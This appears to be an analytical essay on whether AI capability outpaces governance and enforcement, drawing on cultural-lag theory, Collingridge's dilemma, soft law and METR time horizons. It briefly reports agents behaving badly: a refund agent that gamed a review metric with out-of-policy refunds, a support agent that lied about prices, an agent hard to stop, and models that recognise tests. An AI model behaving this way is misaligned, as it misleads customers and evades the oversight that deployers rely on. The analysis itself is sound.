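# Does AI Capability Grow Faster Than Governance and Enforcement, and What Follows for Deployment?

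## The question, its terms and who holds which view

AI governance is the body of laws, standards and internal controls meant to keep AI systems within acceptable limits. A long-standing worry is that AI develops faster than its governance. Developers release new models every few months, while legislatures often take years to pass a statute and companies can be slow to rewrite their procedures. The worry has become more practical since companies began to use agents as well as chatbots. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, whereas an autonomous agent pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as sending an email, changing a database or paying out money, without anyone approving each step. The developer is the company that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that puts it to use. A shop that runs its returns desk on another company's model is only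 a deployer.

Issuing refunds is now an ordinary job for an AI agent. *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025), an announcement from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, describes a voice agent that greets a caller by name, looks up the order and processes the refund. AWS extended the product line on November 30, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

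Such an agent can fail without anyone noticing. Todd's *AI Failures Happen When No One is Looking* retells a CNBC report about a customer-service agent that approved a refund outside company policy, after which the customer left a positive review. The agent had to maximise positive reviews, so it kept approving refunds for weeks before anyone caught it. Virtuwise's *The Quiet Catastrophe* summarises the same report. Both accounts are second-hand, so the details may be inaccurate, but the mechanism is plausible.

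Customers wouldn't notice an error like this because they gain from it, and a manager who watches review scores wouldn't notice because the scores go up. To catch it, someone has to compare the refunds with the policy.

A faulty agent may be easy or awkward to stop. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* that the toilet-paper retailer Who Gives A Crap suspended its support agent after it gave a customer false price information. One user in ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*, a collection of cases from the English accountants' institute, had to switch off her computer to stop an agent working on her inbox. An article on agent governance from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes a similar problem for companies. If a dozen other agents share the faulty agent's access key, revoking the key stops them all but does not affect work already in progress.

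Outsiders will expect the deployer to pay when its AI system causes a loss. Hitachi Research Institute cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misleading advice, and PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes courts, regulators and insurers making businesses pay for policies that their chatbots invented. Responsibility within the company is less clear. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms that divide an agent's model, its infrastructure and its rules among three departments, none of which can later work out who approved a disputed action.

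### Three claims that people tend to run together

The *outpacing claim* is that AI capability (what a system can do when tested) grows faster than the means of controlling it. The *enforcement claim* is that the capacity to enforce rules is what now limits the deployment of autonomous AI. The *planning claim* is that organisations should therefore change how they deploy.

Even if capability grows faster than controls, it doesn't follow that deployment will stall for lack of them, because a firm can deploy without controls.

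*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives the clearest theoretical account of why capability might grow faster than governance and enforcement. In its model, the cost of automating a task, $c_A$, falls as computing gets cheaper and knowledge accumulates. The cost of verifying the result, $c_H$, depends on human time and experience and falls much more slowly. The range of work that agents can carry out therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check, which is a version of the outpacing claim. If the enforcement claim were true, firms would leave to humans any task that is cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues predict that many firms will automate such tasks anyway, because the firm keeps the savings while much of the risk falls on everyone else.

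In their model, scarce human verification limits the *verified* part of what agents produce, and so the value that society gets from them. It does not limit how many agents firms switch on, so calling verification "the binding constraint on growth", as they do, is not quite the enforcement claim.

There is some evidence that agents are being deployed without controls. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, with over 500,000 instances reachable from the internet. OpenClaw gives every session the same set of more than 15 tools, whatever the task. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (2026) reports tests in which an agent able to cite privacy law unprompted still sent unsolicited financial messages to 220 people, because nobody had told it not to. These findings are evidence against a strong enforcement claim, but they don't refute it.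 Hobbyists and small firms may deploy agents without controls while banks and hospitals hold off because the controls are missing, and nobody can count the agents that were never deployed.

Conversely, weak enforcement could still be what keeps agents out of hospitals even if capability stopped growing tomorrow. The planning claim might hold even if both factual claims are false. In the *Intent Drift at SME Scale* tests, four simple controls removed the unlawful messages in every run, and the controlled deployment cost roughly half as much to operate. If that result held widely, firms would have reason to adopt the controls regardless of the pace of AI progress.

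### Enforcement in four steps, at three levels

A rule against out-of-policy refunds does nothing by itself. A person or software has to *detect* that a refund breaks the rule, *decide* what to do, *stop* the agent and impose a *sanction*, meaning a consequence that gives someone a reason to prevent the next breach. Enforcement capacity is the ability to do all of this at the volume and speed at which the system acts. A supervisor who can keep up with a human clerk may be unable to keep up with an agent.

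The work takes place at three levels. For the refund agent it looks roughly like this:

| | State | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Customers complain; officials audit | Staff monitor how clients use the model | Staff compare refunds with the policy |
| Decide | A court or regulator rules on the breach | Staff judge whether the use breaks the contract | A manager or a program judges the refund |
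| Stop | A regulator orders a halt | The developer withdraws access or alters the model | Staff suspend the agent or revoke its access |
| Sanction | Fines, damages | Loss of the contract | Discipline for whoever authorised the agent |

In the review-chasing case, the deployer could presumably have stopped the agent on any day during those weeks, but detection failed, so nothing triggered the other steps. A weak "decide" step is harder to see from outside. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that a human reviewer needs good evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to step in and some way to alter the result. Without these, approval is largely a formality. Sanctions differ from the other steps because they work on people and firms. An agent has nothing at stake, unlike an employee under questioning who could lose a job, so a person or company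 has to bear the consequence, and a record has to show which one.

States rely heavily on deployers to do the enforcing. From January 1, businesses in California must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The business itself has to notice that the customer is stuck and find the person. American bank regulators went further in April 2026. Their guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI but still holds each bank responsible for governing it, according to Joshi and colleagues. Private standards leave a similar gap. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for agents, sets the objective "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but it does not specify the mechanism that would do so at runtime, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

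One answer is runtime enforcement, in which software checks each action against rules before it takes effect. A related design, which AWS now sells, fixes the order of the steps in advance. The Korean journalist 최 (2026) gives the example of a refund in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원*. The agent decides when to start the refund and fills in the order number and the reason. The eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payment then follow in an order the company has set, and the agent cannot skip or reorder them. The company can therefore detect a problem, decide what to do and stop the refund before any money moves.

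### A test for the outpacing claim

The outpacing claim usually appears as a contrast between calendars. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, from a European think tank, sets regulatory processes that take years against technologies that change in months. Legal scholars know the general tendency as the pacing problem. To make it testable, Sienicki and Sienicki write down an inequality:

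$$\tau_{\text{capability}} < \tau_{\text{response}}$$

Here $\tau_{\text{capability}}$ is the typical interval between consequential changes to *deployed* systems, and $\tau_{\text{response}}$ is the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place.

The word "deployed" means that a higher refund limit counts, even if the model stays the same, while a new model that the shop never installs does not. Some of the most consequential changes may involve no new model. Joshi and colleagues describe deployers who relax one confirmation requirement after another, until the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but still only the oversight of a cautious pilot project.

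Even if the inequality holds, the governance gap, the difference between what deployed systems can do and what existing rules and controls effectively cover, does not necessarily widen. Suppose a consequential change arrives every three months and each response takes nine. If people can work on several responses at once, about three changes are awaiting a response at any moment, both this year and in ten years' time. Responses are always late, but the backlog doesn't grow. If the same people can handle only one response at a time, they answer four of the twelve changes that arrive in three years, and the backlog grows without limit. The intervals are the same in both cases, so whether the gap widens depends on how many responses people can work on at once. It also depends on whether the changes are getting bigger.

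Other considerations also limit what we can conclude from the inequality. Sienicki and Sienicki note that existing restrictions may already cover a change, and that a deployer can postpone it until a response is ready. The fixed refund procedure is an example of such a restriction. If the agent cannot pay anyone without a manager's approval, a more capable model changes little about who gets paid, unless it is also better at persuading managers. They also write the gap as a difference, $G(t) = C_{\text{AI}}(t) - C_{\text{control}}(t)$, which widens whenever capability grows faster than control, but they concede that no common scale exists for the two quantities. Even with a common scale, a widening gap might stay within a safe margin for years, and a constant gap might already be dangerous.

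Dates alone can show that governance lags behind AI capability. But to show that capability is outpacing governance in a worrying way, we need cases where deployers put consequential changes into use before anyone could assess or constrain them, and some sign that such cases are becoming more common or more serious.

### A test for the enforcement claim

The limiting factor is the condition whose improvement would increase deployment most if the others stayed the same. Enforcement is one candidate, and there are at least five others: reliability, data and integration, cost, demand, and computing power. The limiting factor can be identified by improving each condition in turn, preferably in practice but otherwise in a thought experiment, and comparing how much deployment increases.

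A condition can be necessary for deployment without being what currently limits it. Suppose the refund agent cannot read the shop's order database. Better enforcement would not get it deployed, because there are no refunds to police. Once the database is connected, the agent may still get too many cases wrong to be worth using, so reliability becomes the limit. The inability to catch misbehaviour becomes the reason to hold the agent back only once it works, has its data, pays for itself and has customers willing to deal with it. Different deployers will face different limits, so there may be no single answer for the whole economy.

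The test is hard to apply for two reasons. First, "improvement" needs a common unit. The natural one is money or effort, so the question becomes how much more deployment the same spending would produce if it went on enforcement instead of, say, integration. Second, reliability and enforcement partly substitute for each other, because a more reliable agent needs less policing and good policing makes a less reliable agent tolerable. The O'Reilly article cites technology chiefs who say they can't trust agents with their data as evidence of missing infrastructure, but the same complaint would fit an agent that makes too many mistakes. The best evidence would come from comparing firms that installed strong runtime controls with similar firms that spent the money on something else, to see which of them then gave their agents more to do.

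### Who asserts the enforcement claim, and who disputes it

The O'Reilly article states the case in favour most plainly. It argues that models are good enough, and that missing infrastructure for identity, permissions, records and accountability keeps agents out of production. Its author discloses that his company, Redpanda, builds such infrastructure. TinyFish's *The Accountability Inversion*, also a company publication, argues that gaps in identity, authorisation and auditing block agents from production, and that these gaps have little to do with how smart the model is. *From Model Risk to Action Risk*, from the commentary site OODA Loop, holds that a mechanical enforcement layer will separate the companies that succeed with agents from those that fail.

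Other writers on agent governance make weaker claims. Joshi and colleagues, university researchers with their own prototype enforcement system, argue that current tools cannot express the rules that organisations need. This claim is about the quality of control and doesn't establish how much deployment would increase if control improved. Dave Chatterjee, in INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026), warns that companies adopt agents precisely to remove the human reviewer. His warning supports the planning claim, but if he is right about the motive, weak oversight is not holding those companies back from deploying agents.

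On the other side, *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities (2026)* attributes limited autonomy to limited reliability. It relies on a 2025 survey of 306 practitioners by Pan and colleagues, who found that reliability was the top development challenge and that 68% of production agents ran for at most ten steps before a human stepped in. Models have improved considerably since then, so the finding may be out of date. Invisible Technologies, a company that sells AI services, blames scattered data and undocumented processes, which it calls "plumbing". *Emergence of Agentic AI (2026)*, a review article, lists governance as one bottleneck alongside system integration and the large amount of computing that agents use. *On Economics of A(S)I Agents*, a forum post, emphasizes the cost of verifying agents' work, which supports the enforcement claim if verification is counted as control but competes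 with it if verification is counted as a cost. Talkdesk's *Retailers are betting on AI agents for holiday shopping* (2026) points to weak demand, citing a survey in which consumers refuse to let agents spend for them. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to be slow for broader human and institutional reasons.

Both camps include commercial interests. Redpanda and AWS sell tools for controlling agents, and Joshi and colleagues list enforcement frameworks from Microsoft, Cisco and the security firm Wallarm. Vendors can also gain from a rival diagnosis. MarTech's *Bad AI customer agent bots are a growing brand risk* describes a study by Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure. The study reports that infrastructure quality predicted the success of customer-service agents better than model choice, team size or budget did.

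## Theories of why law falls behind technology, and the objections

Complaints that law lags behind technology are much older than AI. Scholars have offered three main explanations for the lag: vested interests and habit, ignorance of what a technology will do, and the way government works. Which explanation is right matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, a faster legislature does little to help lawmakers who don't know what to forbid.

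### Cultural lag

The American sociologist William Ogburn proposed the hypothesis of cultural lag in 1922. He distinguished material culture (machines, buildings, goods) from the customs, laws and institutions that help people live with material culture, which he called adaptive culture. An invention changes material conditions, but the rules that suited the old conditions stay in force. People suffer from the mismatch until someone devises better rules and persuades society to adopt them. The lag is the time between the change in conditions and the change in rules.

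Ogburn's main test was compensation for injured American workers. When people worked with hand tools, accidents were few, and it was tolerable to make an injured worker sue whoever was at fault. Factory machinery and railroads made accidents common. No good statistics existed for the early years, so Ogburn estimated deaths by applying a 1913 accident rate to employment figures. By this estimate, about 3,500 men died in industrial work in 1870, and 300,000 between 1870 and 1910. He concluded that the country began to need compensation laws, under which the employer pays without a lawsuit, sometime between 1850 and 1870. Most industrial states did not have them until about 1915, a lag of roughly half a century.

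Ogburn's more convincing explanation for the delay in American workers' compensation laws is that injured workers were one class, while the whole society had to pass the laws, including the people who would pay for them. Most state legislatures met only every two years, but that accounts for a few years of the delay at most. Ignorance doesn't explain it either, since Germany had such a scheme in 1884. Once legislators accepted the idea, it spread quickly. Five states had laws in force at the start of 1912, and 42 of the 48 did ten years later.

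If Ogburn was right, lags should be longest where the people who suffer have little influence over the people who make the rules. He also expected lags to pile up, because he thought inventions were arriving faster and faster. Little's law, a formula from queueing theory, makes this reasoning exact:

$$L = \lambda W$$

Here $\lambda$ is the number of consequential changes per year, $W$ is the average number of years each one waits for an adequate response, and $L$ is the average number waiting at any moment. With a change every three months and a nine-month wait, $L$ is three, as before. If changes come twice as often, it is six, even though nobody has become slower. (This assumes that people can keep up with the higher rate. If they can't, $W$ rises as well.)

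Ogburn's hypothesis was popular into the 1950s, and according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of its reception, many intellectuals kept using it after critics had soundly attacked its subjectivity. Measuring a lag requires a starting date, and because industry grew gradually, as Ogburn admitted, he had to judge when compensation laws became overdue. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, also accuses the hypothesis of selective bias, and collecting only cases of late law would indeed make law look late in general. Briggle and Mitcham, in *Cultural Lag*, an encyclopedia entry, object to treating adaptation as a technical matter of "catching up", since it involves decisions about what kind of society people want. The same difficulty arises with AI, because two people could agree on every fact about refund agents and still disagree about when a law on them was due.

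### Collingridge's dilemma

Ogburn assumed that people could work out the right rule but were slow to adopt it. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British historian of science David Collingridge doubted that they could work it out. Croy (1996) reconstructs his argument in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must be able to change the technology. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. Early on, people can change the technology but don't know what to change, and by the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", in Collingridge's words.

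His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design of cars and the rules for using them, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the harm from leaded petrol. By the time these harms were obvious, whole economies depended on cars.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, explains why a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become better known. Early designs are still changing, and their effects appear only as people deploy them on a large scale and build them into daily life. That same widespread use leads people to adjust their behaviour around the technology and gives some of them an interest in keeping it as it is. If this is right, early rules will tend to miss the harms that turn out to matter, and later rules will be expensive and meet organised resistance. Passing laws faster would not solve the problem, because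 legislators would still be acting before they knew which harms mattered.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and the mistake does little damage before they fix it. His remedies include keeping several technical options open, making systems tolerant of error and managing how entrenched a technology becomes. A system of many small units, for example, is easier to change than one that relies on a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

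By that standard, AI looks hard to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that a small number of models underpin applications in sectors such as healthcare, finance and education. A fault in one model can spread to everything built on it, and a repair after deployment disrupts the people who rely on it. A single deployer can correct its own use of AI more easily. For example, a shop can hold each refund for a day before paying it, or keep a second supplier's model ready.

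Croy's main objection is that corrigibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how bad the mistakes will be. This is the kind of prediction Collingridge ruled out. In 1908, for example, nobody could have priced a programme to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy argues that under complete ignorance there is no reason to prefer the corrigible design to one chosen at random.

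But Croy also points out that ignorance is usually a matter of degree. He notes that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of the electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of the petrol car. The effects of AI agents also seem partly predictable. Shops already know about overpayment, fraud and leaks of customer data from human clerks, so they can estimate what it would cost to guard against them. Surprises are more likely where agents can fail in ways that human clerks don't. For example, agents in a thousand shops could all make the same mistake on the same afternoon if they run on the same model.

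### The pacing problem

Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert set out the pacing problem in 2011. They argued that emerging technologies develop at an accelerating pace, while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures are often in gridlock, courts are slow, and agency rules "ossify", meaning that procedural steps accumulate until officials avoid writing or updating rules. As a result, some technologies are governed by obsolete rules and others by no meaningful rules. In the notation above, $\lambda$ and $W$ both rise, so the backlog should grow faster than Ogburn expected.

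Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog that campaigns against most technology regulation, gives three causes. Inventors combine cheap digital components into new products faster and faster. The public soon comes to expect these products, which makes it hard for officials to take them away. Government also becomes less able to adapt as rules accumulate. The blog reports that the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000 in two decades. But the theory needs a count of how often existing law failed to cope, and a falling price doesn't provide one.

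Its example of the American case against Microsoft is more relevant. The Department of Justice tried to break up the company in the late 1990s, and while the proceedings dragged on, rival browsers removed much of the reason for the case. The law already existed and officials were enforcing it, but the market changed before the case ended. That outcome isn't obviously bad, since competition dealt with much of the problem.

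The blog also gives an example of a regulator that lacked the capacity to enforce the law. Hundreds of "rogue" stem-cell clinics were operating in the United States, and Peter Marks, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, said the agency did not have "the bandwidth to go after all of them at once". A new statute would not have given the agency more inspectors. Long extends the point to AI in *AI v. the Law*, a 2026 post for a Stanford law centre, writing that courts once had to deal with a phone spammer in Kansas, whereas today's spammers are virtual and often hard to identify.

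The phrase "pacing problem" therefore covers both rules that arrive late and a shortage of people to apply existing rules. The clinics multiplied partly because nobody could stop them, which is the opposite of the effect the enforcement claim predicts. A shortage of public enforcement can increase deployment, at least among people willing to break rules.

Technology Liberation Front suggests that innovators may see a "pacing benefit" in law's lag behind technology. It broadly agrees with them, but accepts that some technologies are dangerous enough to need oversight.

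### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe a version of Collingridge's problem for AI, which they call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

Evidence comes slowly partly because tests before release are a poor guide to behaviour afterwards. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks, so a regulator who relied on those scores would have missed the problem. Models have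 also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes a good test result weaker evidence now.

Collingridge was mainly concerned with things that nobody knew, but AI developers know some things that lawmakers don't. They know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems came up and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Lawmakers can learn more of this by requiring disclosure, even before anyone can predict the technology's long-term effects. Bengio and colleagues report that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures of this sort, including incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

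They also restate the pacing problem, which is that technology can change while lawmakers are still at work. The best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some rules, for example, apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve results by letting a model use more computing power when it answers, so a model below the threshold can now do things that the drafters expected only from models above it.

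The example is good because it shows a particular rule becoming less effective. The general contrast between months and years is weaker because it compares AI capability, which may not be in use anywhere, with legislation, the slowest form of governance. Deployment may advance much more slowly than capability.

### Slow adoption as a brake

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute) makes the fullest case that AI spreads through society more slowly than its methods advance. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, a person or firm deciding to adopt a product, and adoption spreading through society. Different things limit the speed of each stage. Better methods can arrive suddenly,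 but products still need building and testing, and people need time to change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electricity for decades, until they redesigned their buildings and production lines around it.

The limits are tightest where errors do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behavior or outcomes, such as estimates of criminal risk. Most used simple, decades-old statistical techniques, and none used modern AI methods. A major reason, they argue, is that complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch beforehand. A sepsis-prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing the tool was partly picking up the doctor's own diagnosis.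 Regulators often reinforce this caution, for instance through medical device approval.

Outside such areas, Narayanan and Kapoor point to how little people relied on AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Use has grown a great deal in the more than two years since, but trying a tool is still different from depending on it.

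This argument makes the outpacing claim less alarming. If harm comes mostly from deployment, and institutions deploy slowly where harm would be worst, then lawmakers have more time than a chart of AI capability suggests. The argument also gives some support to the enforcement claim. A hospital that can't tell when a model is wrong, or can't stop it in time, has good reason to keep it away from patients. If the hospital could detect and stop errors better, it would presumably use the model more.

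The support is only partial, however. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the slow progress of agents on the gap between capability and reliability, and they blame slow adoption in ordinary offices on habits and workflow. Hospitals hold back partly because regulators and courts would act against them, not because public enforcement is weak. As deployers, they lack the capacity to find and stop errors.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 forum post criticizing the essay, accepts that adoption may be slow but attributes this to institutions and denies that it makes the technology normal. The post also disputes the essay's comparison of AI with the personal computer, which people had to buy and install. It instead compares AI with social media, search and the smartphone, which spread in years rather than decades. Finally, it argues that the essay's view that AI products would still need a great deal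 of hand-written code is already out of date, since AI wrote about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

The last point is strong for software, where a company can adopt a tool by downloading it, but weaker for hospitals, the essay's main example. Perhaps the most serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that slow institutions delay only the deployment that passes through them. The post raises this only indirectly, by naming biological weapons as the most concrete catastrophic risk. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to wait for a procurement committee or a change in workflow, and neither did the hobbyists who connected hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw agents to the internet.

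In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor clarified their thesis that a long causal chain connects AI capability to its effects on society, and that people can intervene at many points along it, above all at deployment. They don't expect capability to stall, and they say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of the thesis. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the rival forecast *AI 2027*, had argued that AI which improves itself could undermine it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so a better design cannot remove them.

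They also separate two arguments that readers tend to merge. The economic argument is that greater capability won't overcome the barriers to adoption. The safety argument is that people can keep AI under control without first solving the problem of giving it the right goals. A reader can accept the first and reject the second. The outpacing claim mostly concerns safety, so even good evidence of slow adoption leaves much of it unresolved.

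Slow institutions protect the public only if they delay adoption more than they delay oversight, and an example in the guide casts doubt on whether they do. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of not modernising. Officials who take decades to install a new system may take just as long to write a new rule.

### The case for leaving the law alone

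A different objection is that law isn't behind at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, Dickinson argues that the most useful rules for a new technology are usually very old. Tort law makes people pay for the harm they cause, contract law holds them to their promises, and criminal law punishes fraud whatever tools are used. These rules aren't written for particular machines, so they apply to a new one from the day it goes on sale. So do consumer protection laws that forbid deception in general terms. The Canadian tribunal that held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's advice did so without a statute on chatbots.

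Dickinson thinks that lawmakers who write special rules for each technology usually make things worse, and concludes that "the law must not chase it". He describes a recurring cycle, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, come to fear it and then legislate. In his view, legislators cannot gather the detailed, changing knowledge they would need to write a good specific rule, so they guess. Large companies have the most at stake and the best lobbyists, so they shape the rules to suit themselves. When Mississippi required social-media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and another, Mastodon, said it did not have the means to comply. Bad rules then stay in place because law is hard to change. Dickinson largely agrees with the pacing theorists about how slow government is, but they want new legal tools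 and he wants lawmakers to attempt less. He thinks new laws should be "rare, modest, and general".

If he is right, the number of AI statutes is a poor measure of the governance gap, because general law already fills much of it. The computing-power threshold also supports his view, since it was a specific rule that began to go out of date when the technology changed.

The weakness of general law is that it mostly acts after harm has occurred, and only if someone brings a case. A victim has to notice the harm, connect it to an AI system, find out which company was responsible, prove legal fault and recover enough to justify the expense. Customers who receive refunds they weren't entitled to will not sue. If an agent wrongly refuses $10 to each of 100,000 people, the total is $1 million, but hardly anyone will sue over $10. Some harms are also larger than any company could pay for.

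Bengio and colleagues are undecided on whether existing liability law is adequate, but they identify further obstacles. A harm can be difficult to trace to a particular design choice, especially when companies keep their risk management private. Responsibility is spread across the developer, the company that built the application, the deployer and the user. Agents that act with less human oversight add to the uncertainty.

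Ogburn's case of factory accidents comes close to an experiment in relying on general law. The law of negligence applied to these accidents from the beginning, but judges then gave employers several defences. Under one of them, which reached American courts in 1841, an employer was not liable if a fellow worker had caused the accident. Even after New York amended its law to help workers, insurers there paid out in only one of every eight injury cases reported to them. In a study of 902 New York accidents, 44% of the victims received nothing. In Illinois, only 53% of the injured workers who received compensation had it within two years.

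Workers' compensation laws meant that injured workers no longer had to prove fault, so payment became almost automatic. Safety campaigns began at about the same time. The accident rate in a group of iron and steel plants had been falling since 1907, and it fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. Ogburn didn't credit the laws with the whole decline, but employers who expect to pay for each accident have a reason to prevent accidents.

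The episode counts against the view that courts will manage on their own, but less strongly against Dickinson's preference for general rules. Compensation laws covered accidents at work, whatever the cause, and changed what a victim had to prove. Because they did not regulate any particular machine, they have aged better than a statute on steam hammers would have. Lawmakers could similarly leave AI models unregulated and require any business that automates payments to keep records and to compensate customers for errors without making them sue.

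### Soft law

Many writers on the pacing problem recommend soft law, meaning guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and other measures that no court enforces directly. People can write it quickly, test it, drop what fails and apply it across borders. Marchant argues for it in Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He recalls discussions 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology.

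Soft law shortens the time needed to write a rule, but somebody still has to enforce it. Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two thirds had no public mechanism to ensure they delivered what they promised. The share without effective enforcement may be higher, since a mechanism can exist on paper and do nothing. The database dates from 2021, before companies deployed AI agents widely.

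The programmes that worked better tended to have legitimacy and some indirect means of enforcement. Marchant's best example is stem-cell research, where researchers need to publish and top journals require them to show that they followed agreed standards. Insurers can also refuse to cover a company that ignores a guideline, and courts can treat an established industry standard as the measure of reasonable care. More than a dozen governments have issued guidelines on self-driving vehicles, and companies have reason to follow them to avoid stricter regulation.

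Some soft law moves enforcement from the state to an editor, an insurer or a judge, who can withhold something a company wants. They still have to find out whether the company complied. If neither an insurer nor a regulator can inspect an AI agent's records, the insurer is no better able to check compliance.

Soft law can work without outside enforcement when companies benefit from complying. For example, companies follow technical standards that make their products work together because they would otherwise lose customers. Marchant concedes that AI is a harder problem because some guidelines, such as those asking companies not to manipulate people, would reduce profits. Competition makes compliance harder still, since a developer that delays a release for extra testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 twelve companies published or updated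 frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but they find only limited evidence on how well voluntary measures work over the long term. Technology Liberation Front argues that the pacing problem makes objections to soft law increasingly irrelevant because the older methods can't keep up. That may be a reason to try soft law, but it doesn't show that companies follow it.

### The size of the lag

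None of these theories fixes how long the lag is. The answer depends on when the clock starts and stops, and reasonable people can choose differently even for a case that ended a century ago. Ogburn's example of accident compensation gives results from 65 years down to nothing:

| The clock starts | The clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1850, the early end of Ogburn's range | 1915, when most industrial states had compensation laws | 65 years |
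| 1870, the late end of his range | 1915 | 45 years |
| 1884, when Germany had shown what such a law could look like | 1915 | 31 years |
| 1884 | Start of 1912, when five states had laws in force | 28 years |
| It never starts, because negligence law already applied | | None |

For AI, the lag has even more possible start and end points. It could start when a developer demonstrates a capability, when deployers put it to use, or when it first does harm. It could end when a legislature passes a statute, when an official first enforces it, or when companies change what they do. Measuring from the demonstration to the first enforcement will give a long lag, while measuring from the first harm and counting a ruling under old law as a response may give a short one.

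Whether the lag is growing is a separate question. Answering it would take at least two estimates of $\lambda$ and $W$, made years apart with the same definitions. The pacing theorists expect both to rise, but falling prices for computing or gene sequencing are only indirect evidence about $\lambda$. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to think that $\lambda$ is lower for deployed systems than for AI capability, but that doesn't show whether it is rising. Even good estimates of $\lambda$ and $W$ wouldn't measure how much harm each delay does. Ogburn thought that researchers should measure the length of each lag and the severity of its effects case by case.

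## Measurements of how fast AI capability grows

Several groups have measured how fast the models underlying deployed AI systems improve, but nobody has counted how often consequential changes reach those systems. The best-known figures come from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It expresses a model's capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

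### How METR builds a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average does. If one person needs two hours and another eight, the task counts as four hours long. An AI agent makes six separate attempts at each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.

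For each model, METR fits a curve of success against task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

$$\log\left(\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}\right)=\alpha-\beta\log_2 t$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time $t$. A more capable model has a higher $\alpha$, while $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which works out as $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success but only 25 minutes for 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted.

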